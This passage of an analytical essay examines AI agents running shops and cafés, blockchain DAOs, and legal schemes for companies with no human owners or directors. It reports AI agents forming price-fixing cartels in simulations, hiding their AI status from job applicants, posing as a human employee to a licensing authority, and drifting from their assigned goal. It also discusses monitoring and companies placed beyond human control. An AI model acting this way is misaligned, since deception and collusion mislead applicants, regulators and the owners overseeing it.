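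Holmstrom and Milgrom's several-task model predicts this neglect when only one task is rewarded. A refund lowers the balance, and honesty adds nothing to the score. Yet the misconduct did not reliably lead to higher balances than competitors had. In an Arena round on 24 July, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

Unlike the trading programs that learned to collude, these agents wrote their offers down, so their price-fixing would be easier to detect. But the owner may benefit from the cartel, so regulators would probably need access to the messages too.

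The test encourages some of this behaviour. It tells the agent to do whatever it takes, an instruction few careful owners would give a manager, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat a lie to a supplier as a bluff in a game. Andon Labs itself observed that models can rationalise misconduct when they don't think it affects real people. The cartel figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in a real shop would fix prices. Even so, the goal does leave out unpaid refunds and likely fines. An owner could subtract these from the score, but would have to anticipate each kind of misconduct.

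### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the books, candles and games, and set the prices and opening hours. It held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers.

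Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports Luna's explanation that telling them "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This reasoning made sense for filling the jobs, but withholding the information was unfair to applicants who might not have wanted the job had they known.

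Luna has no legal position in the business. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It also employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and if Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the wages. The shop belongs to Vendings and Stuff, which is now a company owned by Andon Labs. Claudius chose the name for its vending business. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that monitoring software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff when Luna breaks a rule. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, says they would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

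Luna is therefore a manager, and Andon Labs does the work of a board because it chose the goal, watches the results, and is responsible for the company.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In May, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and monthly revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Sales fell short of that revenue estimate. After about five months, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, or $4,000 a month, and had a little over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Andon Labs' bill for the AI model came to another $20,000 or so.

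Luna was partly to blame for the loss, because it ordered too many kinds of scented candle and charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. But five months' rent came to $37,500, nearly twice the revenue, so the shop would have lost money even if stock and staff had been free. Renting a shop on Union Street is the kind of decision that owners and boards make, and it probably mattered more than any of Luna's prices.

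The owner may not mainly want profit either. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, says the purpose is to measure what AI can do. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs. On either view, an embarrassing failure that makes the news could be worth more to the owner than a good week's sales, and Luna's stated goal doesn't account for this.

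### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened but later lost track of it, and for months it responded with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

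Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna was lenient again in July, when an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". Luna was then running on Fable 5, which formed cartels in most of Andon Labs' simulations. The same model can evidently act ruthlessly in one business and too leniently in another. The two tests differ in so many ways, including the instructions, that nobody can say which difference matters most. But an owner would be unwise to predict an agent's conduct in a shop from the model's name or its simulation score.

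Luna was kind to its employees but not reliable on workers' rights. Etailment, citing *Der Spiegel*, says that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna overlooked labour law unless the employees paid attention to it. Petersson welcomed Luna's friendliness but pointed out that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests. Somebody has to decide how much profit to give up to treat staff decently, because the instruction to make a profit doesn't specify this.

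### A café without pastries

Andon Labs also signed a lease for a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). It put an agent called Mona in charge, with a budget of about $21,000. Mona at first ran on Google's Gemini model, and its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

Mona was good at setting things up. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection. But when Mona applied for a licence to serve alcohol, it posed as an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to give a human priority. Mona's instructions did not tell it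 to do whatever it takes, and the application went to a real authority, so such deception is not confined to simulations.

The daily ordering went worse. Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoil, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that the agent forgets an old order once the record of it no longer fits in the text the model can process. By 12 May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000.

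Six months later, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that on many days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) gives one likely reason. During the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball, and customers who came for lunch walked out.

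Suppose a café buys 20 buns for $1 each, sells 12 of them for $4 each and throws away the other eight. It still makes $28. If it buys none, it wastes nothing but earns nothing from buns, and it may also lose the coffee sales that go with them. Mona's official goal was profit, which would have favoured buying the buns. The agent in effect replaced that goal with a narrower one, avoiding waste, which was easier to see in its records. An owner who sets a good goal still has to check which goal the agent is pursuing from day to day.

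### Skyfall's plan to buy a company

Andon Labs builds its shops from scratch, while the startup Skyfall AI wants to hand an existing business to AI. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* describes the plan, which Skyfall announced in July 2026. Skyfall would pay up to $1 million for a small online shop or a company that sells software to other businesses. Its AI would then control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall had not named the business it meant to buy.

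Earlier AI chief executives had much less power. The Chinese games company NetDragon gave the title to a program called Tang Yu in 2022, and the spirits company Dictador gave it to a robot called Mika, but human executives still made the major decisions at both companies.

An established business would be a fairer test than a new gift shop, because it already has customers and past sales to compare with. Skyfall's target of doubling revenue within six months is less well chosen, because a company can do that while losing money. Suppose an online shop buys lamps for $30 and sells 100 a month at $50, making a profit of $2,000 on revenue of $5,000. If the AI cuts the price to $29 and sells 350, revenue more than doubles to $10,150, but the shop loses $350. Skyfall has promised to publish its failures, so outsiders may be able to check whether profit rose as well.

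The human duties in the plan are mostly paperwork, but they may grow beyond that. Whoever files the taxes has to decide whether to trust the AI's accounts. Skyfall, as the owner, could also replace the AI or sell the business, whatever the AI's title.

### From a two-day task to a year of trading

These losses may seem odd when models do so well on difficult tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tests are unreliable above that level.

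A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can check the result and try again, but a shop can't redo a day's trading. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each day without a serious mistake, its chance of getting through a year without one is 0.99^365, or less than 3%. To have an even chance, it could make a serious mistake on only about one day in 527.

That calculation is too harsh in one way, because a shop can survive most mistakes. The eggs cost a few dollars, and the café opened as usual the next day. Over a year, it matters more whether the agent notices its errors and remembers the lesson. Claudius brought back its discounts within days, and Luna forgot its own rules on lateness. Test tasks depend much less on memory, because they usually have a clear end and come with the information the model needs.

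Agents also usually get one task at a time. But the agent that the *Fortune* journalists tested had to buy supplies for a conference while dozens of requests came in at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before. Petersson said that it is very good with a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. Trading is even harder when customers try to trick an agent, and customers who leave without buying may never tell it why.

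Petersson thinks agents do better the simpler the business is. He told *Fortune* that automation was zero years away for a vending machine company, about two for something like Walmart and about five for health care. The order seems right, since the vending machines became profitable and the shops with human staff did not. The dates look optimistic, because his agents cannot yet run even a two-person shop at a profit.

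Luna and Mona have kept trading for months, but this is weaker evidence that they can manage alone than it seems, because people were there to correct them. To test whether Luna could manage alone, Andon Labs would have to stop reminding it of its rules and correcting its mistakes about labour law. Andon Labs can hardly do that while real employees depend on those corrections.

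## Blockchain organisations that have no board

Luna's shop needed a company to sign the lease and employ the staff. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, tries to do without one. It keeps its money in programs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many separate computers store and check. People who hold its digital tokens vote on changes to its rules. Most DAOs have replaced directors with code and votes rather than with AI. Several have run long enough to encounter exceptions their code did not cover.

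### Code, tokens and votes

A smart contract is a program that holds digital money and pays it out when events meet the conditions in its code. No employee has to approve the payment, and usually none can stop it.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a large example, Lido, based on a complaint against it. Lido collects ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from users and passes it to validators, whose computers check new transactions and earn rewards for doing so. Users get 90% of each reward, and the validator and Lido get 5% each. According to the complaint, Lido had more than $30 billion of ether with validators, which would earn Lido about $50 million a year.

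Splitting a reward is routine at Lido, but choosing the validators requires a vote. Anyone who holds Lido's token, LDO, can propose and vote on decisions, and each holder's share of the votes matches their share of the tokens. Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing* lists two kinds of vote. Smart contracts can carry out the result of a vote held on the blockchain. A vote held elsewhere only signals what the holders want, so people have to act on it.

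In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, tried to classify such organisations. The simplest is a smart contract between a fixed number of parties. A customer might lock up $500 for a website, and the program releases the money when the customer accepts the work. An autonomous agent is at the other extreme, and needs no particular human to be involved or even to know that it exists. Buterin's examples are a computer virus and a cloud computing service that uses its profits to rent more servers.

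Buterin placed two kinds of organisation between these extremes. In a decentralised organisation, people make the decisions and code enforces the procedure. In a true DAO, software makes the decisions and hires people for tasks it can't do itself, which he summed up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". He admitted that the line is hard to draw, because whoever controls the software's information can control its decisions. He distinguished the two by how members regard a majority colluding to steer the organisation, which is a fault in a DAO but intended in a decentralised organisation.

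By that test, Lido is a decentralised organisation, and so are most bodies that now call themselves DAOs, because their founders intended token holders to steer them. AI agents rarely have a role in governance, even in projects that combine agents with blockchain technology. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 such projects. Of the 750 with usable descriptions, only ten described agents that take part in governance.

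### A token worth one dollar

MakerDAO's narrow goal was to issue a digital token called Dai and keep it worth one US dollar. Holders of a second token, MKR, governed the system.

To get Dai, a borrower locks up ether in a program called a vault. Suppose ether costs $200 and the rules require collateral worth at least 1.5 times the debt. A borrower locks up 50 ether, worth $10,000, and receives 6,000 new Dai. If ether falls below $180, the collateral is worth less than the required $9,000, so the program auctions the ether for Dai to cancel the debt, and the borrower keeps any ether left over. As long as every auction covers the debt, each remaining Dai has more than a dollar of collateral behind it.

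The program depends on outside data sources, called oracles, to report the price of ether, and on outside bidders, called keepers, to buy the collateral. Keepers mostly use bots, and only about four were active in early 2020.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, as fear of the coronavirus spread, ether and other cryptocurrencies lost over half their value in 36 hours. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that a rush to trade congested the Ethereum network and sharply raised its transaction fees. Borrowers had an hour to repay Dai or add collateral, but many could not get their transactions through. About 1,200 vaults had too little collateral, and the program started 4,447 auctions.

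The Maker Foundation, which supported the project, ran one of the keepers. Technical problems kept its bot from bidding properly for several hours. Another keeper ran out of Dai. The other two began bidding almost nothing, and often won because nobody outbid them. ForkLog cites a count of 1,462 such auctions, some selling as much as 50 ether, and Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* puts the value of the ether at over $8 million.

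In the example above, suppose ether has fallen to $130 when the auction starts. The 50 ether are still worth $6,500, enough to cover the debt of 6,000 Dai. If so few people bid that someone wins with a bid of zero, the winner gets all the ether, the 6,000 Dai have nothing behind them, and the borrower loses the $500 that should have been left over.

The price of Dai was misleading. Borrowers needed Dai to repay their debts and keepers needed it to bid, so it became scarce and at one point traded at almost $1.13. A manager watching only for a fall below a dollar would have seen no problem while millions of Dai lost their backing.

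The crash that triggered the auctions also congested the network that every keeper used and drained the supply of Dai, so many keepers could fail at once. If four keepers each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 times. As with Waymo's cars and their shared pool of assistants, the parts of the system were much more tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, than their number suggests. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the mechanism worked well most of the time but could not keep operating normally that day.

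### What the token holders had to decide

When auctions raise too little to cover losses, the program creates new MKR and sells it for Dai. This dilutes existing holders' stakes, which gives them a reason to govern carefully. MakerDAO put the shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai. The Defiant's *Ether Plunge Tests DeFi Giant While Ripple Effects Have Just Begun* (2020) reported a shortfall of $4 million on 13 March, while The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) gave $6 million. By 29 March the program had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each.

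People had to make the other repairs. Members considered an emergency shutdown but decided against it. MKR holders then voted to adjust the auctions to what the Ethereum network could handle, and changed other settings to bring Dai back down to a dollar. They also voted to accept USDC, a token linked to the dollar, as collateral, because its price would not fall with ether's. An ordinary company with directors issues USDC, so the system now relied partly on that company. Modern Consensus' *MakerDAO debt auction* reports that a technical fault blocked 20 auctions of new MKR, worth about 1 million Dai, and that the community had to decide what to do about them.

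The programs had followed their rules, but the borrowers had reason to expect auctions with real competition. According to The Block, the borrowers received up to $2.5 million less collateral than they might have if the auctions had worked. That September, MakerDAO decided not to compensate them. Compensation would probably have come at the expense of MKR holders, who also controlled the vote. A company's directors can face a similar conflict between owners and customers, but the goal of keeping Dai at one dollar does not determine what users are owed when the system's rules produce unfair results.

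### The theft from The DAO

In 2016, a venture capital fund called The DAO ran into a more basic problem. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a scholarly history of the term, identifies the fund as the first DAO to attract wide attention. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects the fund should pay for.

In June 2016 an attacker noticed that the fund's code paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker's program could therefore request the same money repeatedly before the balance changed, and it removed about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. Although the code had run exactly as written, most investors considered this theft. Some people argued that the code was the whole agreement, so the attacker had broken no rule.

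Ethereum's developers, acting from outside the fund, wrote a new version of the blockchain's software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Most of the network adopted this version in July. Those who objected to rewriting the record kept running the old version, which is now known as Ethereum Classic.

Buterin had described a similar but smaller case. In 2013 Bitcoin's blockchain split because one version of its software accepted a block of transactions that another version rejected. The operators of the largest pools of computers met in an online chat and agreed which branch to abandon, and the other branch overtook it within six hours. In both cases people handled an exception, as a board would, although nobody had appointed them to do it.

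### Nobody appears for Ooki

Some founders have chosen a DAO hoping that nobody would have to answer for the business. bZeroX, a limited liability company, ran software for borrowing money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 it transferred control of the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki, and the software kept running and collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trades in America, alleged that the founders expected the DAO to put the business beyond regulators' reach, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023).

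The CFTC sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform and failing to check its customers' identities. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so Judge William Orrick treated the allegations as true and gave judgment by default in June 2023. The law applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who act together without forming a company.

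A judge ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542, permanently banned it from trading and registration, and ordered its website taken down, according to a CFTC statement (2023). The CFTC had already found the founders liable, as members of the DAO, for debts arising from its violations. The website was easier to shut down than the software because ordinary companies host websites and have to obey court orders. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that a default judgment has limited force as a precedent.

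### Why a token holder may be a partner

In December 2023, Andrew Samuels sued Lido and four investment firms, arguing that Lido should have registered its LDO tokens as securities. He had bought about 132 of them and sold them at a loss. At first nobody responded for Lido. A proposal on its forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, pointed out that failing to respond had not helped Ooki. Holders of 51.2 million tokens, about 5% of the billion the founders created, voted to appoint a company called Dolphin CL to respond.

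Dolphin argued that Lido was autonomous software that ran without human management. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in November 2024. The complaint alleged that Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees, and he called these "the actions of an entity run by people".

He then turned to California's partnership law, under which two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they intend to. Limited liability generally requires someone to register a company, so founders who register nothing can become partners by default. Partners are normally liable "jointly and severally", which means a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them.

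If a court awards $10 million against a DAO, a partner who holds a tenth of the tokens may have to pay all of it and then try to recover the other partners' shares. Under the proportional liability that Armour and Eidenmüller considered, that partner would owe $1 million, while a shareholder in a corporation would normally owe nothing.

Samuels claimed that only token holders able to take a meaningful part in running the business were partners. Chhabria found his allegations sufficient against three of the firms. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens and reportedly guided Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and promised to take part in governance. Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege that it had done anything to govern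 Lido.

At this stage Chhabria had to assume that the allegations were true, so he decided only that the case could continue. Later evidence could show that the partnership includes just the founders, or everyone who has voted. DL News quotes a lawyer who says the decision sets no precedent. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes an earlier, similar case in which users sued alleged partners in Ooki's predecessor over stolen funds, and the court let part of the claim proceed.

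This approach gives injured people someone to sue, but it also discourages oversight, because investors who study proposals and vote risk unlimited liability while passive token holders may be safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) suggests that investors may prefer DAOs registered as LLCs in Wyoming or Utah. Argentina's plans also provide for registered DAOs.

Lido has come to look more like an ordinary company, with token holders in roughly the position of shareholders who oversee hired managers. Token holders still govern Lido, but its foundations have executives, including Vasiliy Shapovalov, one of Lido's founders. According to Lido's *Recap* (2026), token holders control treasury spending and can intervene in the foundations, which publish yearly accounts.

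### Who holds the votes

A few people decide most token votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) examined delegates, who vote with tokens that other holders assign to them. Thirteen delegates had over half of the delegated voting power in Compound, a lending system, and sixteen did in Uniswap, an exchange. At ENS, which registers names on Ethereum, one delegate had half.

Even fewer people can decide a given vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a study of more than 370 proposals at Compound and Uniswap, which found that as few as three to five voters could decide most outcomes. Low turnout probably explains part of the difference. If holders of only 30% of the voting power take part, a group with 16% can win. Across a wider set of DAOs, voters who each had more than 5% of the vote on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025).

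Some of this concentration comes from rules that were meant to improve security or participation. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that delegation adds to it, as do requirements to register or lock up tokens before voting. Delegation lets a busy holder vote through someone else, for example, but most holders choose from the same few well-known delegates.

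Concentrated ownership is common in companies too, but a director who approves a deal owes loyalty to the company as a whole. Dragonfly's vote to sell tokens to itself shows why that duty matters, because a DAO's code can count such a vote correctly without checking whether the price was fair to the other holders.

Whoever controls the contracts may be able to override the voters. Justin Sun, a large investor in the cryptocurrency project World Liberty Financial, alleges in a 2026 lawsuit that the project froze his tokens and removed his voting rights. CryptoPotato's *Justin Sun Scores Court Win Against World Liberty Financial* reports that he called the arrangement "a dictatorship wearing the mask of a DAO". World Liberty denies his accusations and has sued him for defamation.

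### AI agents in token votes

AI could help with low turnout, since small holders have little reason to spend time reading proposals. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes systems that summarise proposals, recommend votes to different kinds of holder and draft new proposals. Other systems flag proposals whose code does something different from their description. Benedict reported in 2025 that some DAOs were experimenting with AI to allocate voting power. A few projects let an agent vote, such as Governatooorr, an AI delegate that is one of the ten projects in *Web3 x AI Agents*.

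*DAO-AI* (2025) tested how an agent would have voted on 3,382 past proposals. Its simulated votes matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because the winning side typically had an overwhelming majority. If 90% of proposals pass, a program that always votes yes will match 90% of the outcomes. The token's price, or the money held in the system, was about as likely to rise after proposals the agent endorsed as after those humans adopted. The agent's judgment matters most in the roughly 250 cases where it disagreed with the outcome, and the agreement rate cannot show which side was right.

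*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes to remove human voters in stages. In the last stage, AI agents that represent different groups of stakeholders score each proposal against weighted criteria, and the total is final. Somebody still has to choose the weights, which amounts to choosing the organisation's goal. Suppose a proposal scores 8 out of 10 for security and 4 for cost, and needs a weighted average of 5 to pass. With equal weights it gets 6 and passes, but if cost counts for 80% it gets 4.8 and fails.

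*Toward Web 4.0* suggests limiting AI agents to a fixed share of voting power, and finds that no current DAO does so. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because a blockchain records which account cast a vote but not whether a person or a program controls that account. In DAOs where three to five voters can decide most outcomes, an AI model could also determine those outcomes without holding any votes, if those voters all followed its advice.

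## Companies with neither owners nor directors under existing law

Lido's investors may face unlimited liability partly because nobody registered Lido as a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that a founder can register an ordinary limited liability company, put a program in charge of it and then leave. Nobody would own the company or sit on its board, but it could sign contracts, hold property and sue.

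### The rule that directors must be human

It is harder to remove all the people from a corporation than from an LLC. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person (a human being), so neither a program nor another company can be a director. Bayern concluded in 2015 that this rule made a corporation without humans impossible.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, disagreed. He relied on section 141(a), which puts a board in charge unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. If a charter gives the board's powers to someone else, whoever receives them also takes on the board's duties. On his reading, the human-director rule applies only to corporations that have a board, and a charter can eliminate the board.

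LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation. Its charter stated that it would have no board and that a company called BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual report for 2016 that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

This shows what the registry will accept, but a court could still disagree. Delaware has a separate rule for close corporations, which are meant for businesses with few shareholders. The rule, reproduced in Justia's *Management by stockholders* (2020), lets shareholders run the business without a board, but they then count as directors and bear all of a director's liabilities. A judge might ask why legislators wrote that rule if any corporation could hand its board's duties to an LLC with no assets.

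LoPucki also compared company types in eight jurisdictions outside the United States. All eight required a new company to have at least one owner but allowed that owner to be another company. The table shows five of the eight as he described them in 2018.

| Company type | Can two companies own each other? | Human post the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | Yes | None |
| United Kingdom company | No | One director |
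| German private limited company | Yes | One director |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Yes | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | No | One managing director |

A Cayman LLC had to have a member at all times, but two Cayman LLCs could be each other's members, with no human in either. British law blocked this by barring a company from being a member of its own parent and by requiring at least one human director. LoPucki thought a founder could weaken the director requirement by also appointing two companies as directors, which would outvote the human.

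Where the law requires a human director, that person can be a director in name only. Directors must by law act in the company's interest, but shareholders who can replace them at any time usually get their way, and some firms advertise directors for hire. A program that controlled the shares could therefore instruct the directors. India's rule explicitly requires little more than a nominal role. The designated partners must file the firm's documents and pay the penalties if the firm breaks the filing rules. This gives the state someone to fine, but nobody has to choose the firm's goal, oversee the program or deal with exceptions.

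### The last member leaves

LLCs are more flexible because a private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of their rules. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposes using an LLC as a legal shell for software. Its example is a network of vending machines run by software that hires people to install and stock the machines, checks that they have done it and pays them in Bitcoin. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps.

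The founder first registers an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody now disputes that this is legal, although lawyers once considered one-owner companies a loophole.

The founder then adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a program decides. The program does not have to be a member, which helps because the Delaware Code's definition of a "person" for LLCs lists humans, companies, trusts and governments but does not mention software. A program's output can still bind a company. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern describes a colleague whose pay rise came from a bulk computer process. The employer owed the new salary even though perhaps no human knew the figure.

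A court might find a promise to follow a program too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements and that the founder can make the terms as definite as necessary. But he requires that others be able to verify what the program decided. This is easy if the program reorders drinks when a vending machine is half empty, but harder if the program is an AI agent that may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The company would then need a reliable record of each decision.

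In the third step, the founder transfers the machines and the software rights to the LLC. This is uncontroversial, since LLCs can own property.

The last step, the founder's resignation, is a problem because the Delaware Code generally requires an LLC with no members to dissolve. The exception is that the last member's personal representative, such as an executor, has 90 days to agree to continue the company, or a different period if the operating agreement sets one. According to the text on FindLaw, the representative must also agree to the admission of a new member. The exception suits a family business whose owner has died. A founder who wants no successor could try setting a period of 100 years in the agreement, but a court might well refuse to let a period meant for finding a new member be used to avoid having one.

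Other states look more promising for LLCs without members. Florida, Washington and Wyoming base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves by default after 90 days without members. Bayern points out that this rule is not among the dissolution rules that the model act bars operating agreements from changing. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves.

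### Would a court allow it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would reject the last step. One of his arguments in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), as summarised by Bayern, is that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law lets an LLC survive for a time without members. The drafters of the model act also deliberately allowed "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until someone needs a ready-made company.

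Bayern's answer to the argument from definitions is convincing, but his examples don't show that legislators meant to allow a company that will never have an owner again. A shelf company is meant to get an owner later, and New York's exception covers a temporary gap. LoPucki, who thinks companies without human controllers are possible by other routes, calls Bayern's reading of both statutes questionable.

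Bayern also argues that a court would probably face the question too late to do much about it. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The seller has already received a fair price. If a judge dissolved the company, it would be unclear who should get the house or who would benefit.

Bayern adds that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. But winding up means paying debts and disposing of property, so a program running a vending business during that time would have no authority to expand into another city.

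### Members without power

Another version of Bayern's method avoids the problem of having no members. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company always has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Delaware's definition of a person includes LLCs, and LoPucki accepts that this version works. Delaware stops a corporation's subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule. This version seems the most likely of Bayern's methods to survive a challenge.

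He also suggests keeping members but leaving them unable to make decisions. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision. The founder pays 20 of them extra to vote no every time. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so the program stays in control. Bayern (2019) asks whether such a company differs from one with no members. One difference is that a member can ask a court to dissolve the company. But Bayern notes that courts rarely do this to break a deadlock, and the members could promise in advance not to ask.

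If one state accepts one of these methods, companies that use it could operate in other states too, because American courts judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it is registered. For example, a company that is valid in Virginia could operate in California, although California could still regulate what it does there.

Legislators who want to prevent this would do better to require every company to have a human who can overrule the program. Denying legal personhood to AI would not be enough by itself, because the LLC is the legal person and the program only supplies its decisions. A ban on AI directors would not apply to a company that has no directors. Bayern thinks legislatures could easily amend their LLC statutes. LoPucki doubts it, because states compete for registrations and a founder could choose a state with looser rules.

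### LoPucki's case against them

Bayern sees little extra danger in these companies, since a program with one willing person or company acting for it can already do nearly everything they could. LoPucki answers that even a morally lax person would refuse some acts that a program might carry out. The state can also threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can apply pressure.

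He expects these companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest helps most. A program that encrypts people's files can collect a ransom in bitcoin without help, but it would struggle to rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could invent a human identity, but that would be a crime and might be discovered. An LLC gives it a lawful identity, and the people it hires can appear in person where necessary.

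LoPucki argues that nobody can deter such a company from its goal, although penalties might change how it pursues that goal. This leaves more room for control than his warnings suggest, because a program that seeks only profit will avoid a fraud if the expected penalty is large enough. But the company cannot lose more than it has. If it owns $30,000 and a fraud would bring in $40,000, with a 50% chance that the authorities catch it and take everything, the fraud gains the company $5,000 on average, whether the fine is $100,000 or $10 million. A human manager facing prison might refuse to commit the same fraud. Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem, since it is better suited to accidents than to deliberate crime.

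Enforcement is harder still because the program can copy itself into new companies, which cost as little as $70 each to form in some places. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. If a program had a company in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and with 22 jurisdictions it would be about 90%. The chance would be lower if governments copied each other's bans.

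The authorities may also not know which companies to look for. LoPucki cites an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. The experiment predates LoPucki's 2018 article, so checks may have changed since. LoPucki wanted governments to ban algorithmic control of companies and make every company reveal who benefits from it, but he expected strong opposition from people who use anonymous companies for other reasons.

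His argument is a forecast, and it fits an online business much better than a robotaxi company, which needs permits and has cars that the authorities can seize. Most founders of ordinary businesses have little reason to use Bayern's method. Limited liability already protects owners from the company's debts, and a founder who gives up ownership also gives up the right to the profit. A company without owners would therefore tend to attract people with unusual motives, some of them harmless. LoPucki's list of likely founders includes terrorists, philanthropists who don't trust charities to follow their wishes, curious programmers, and people who want to avoid blame for what the program does.

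### Finding an owner for abandoned software

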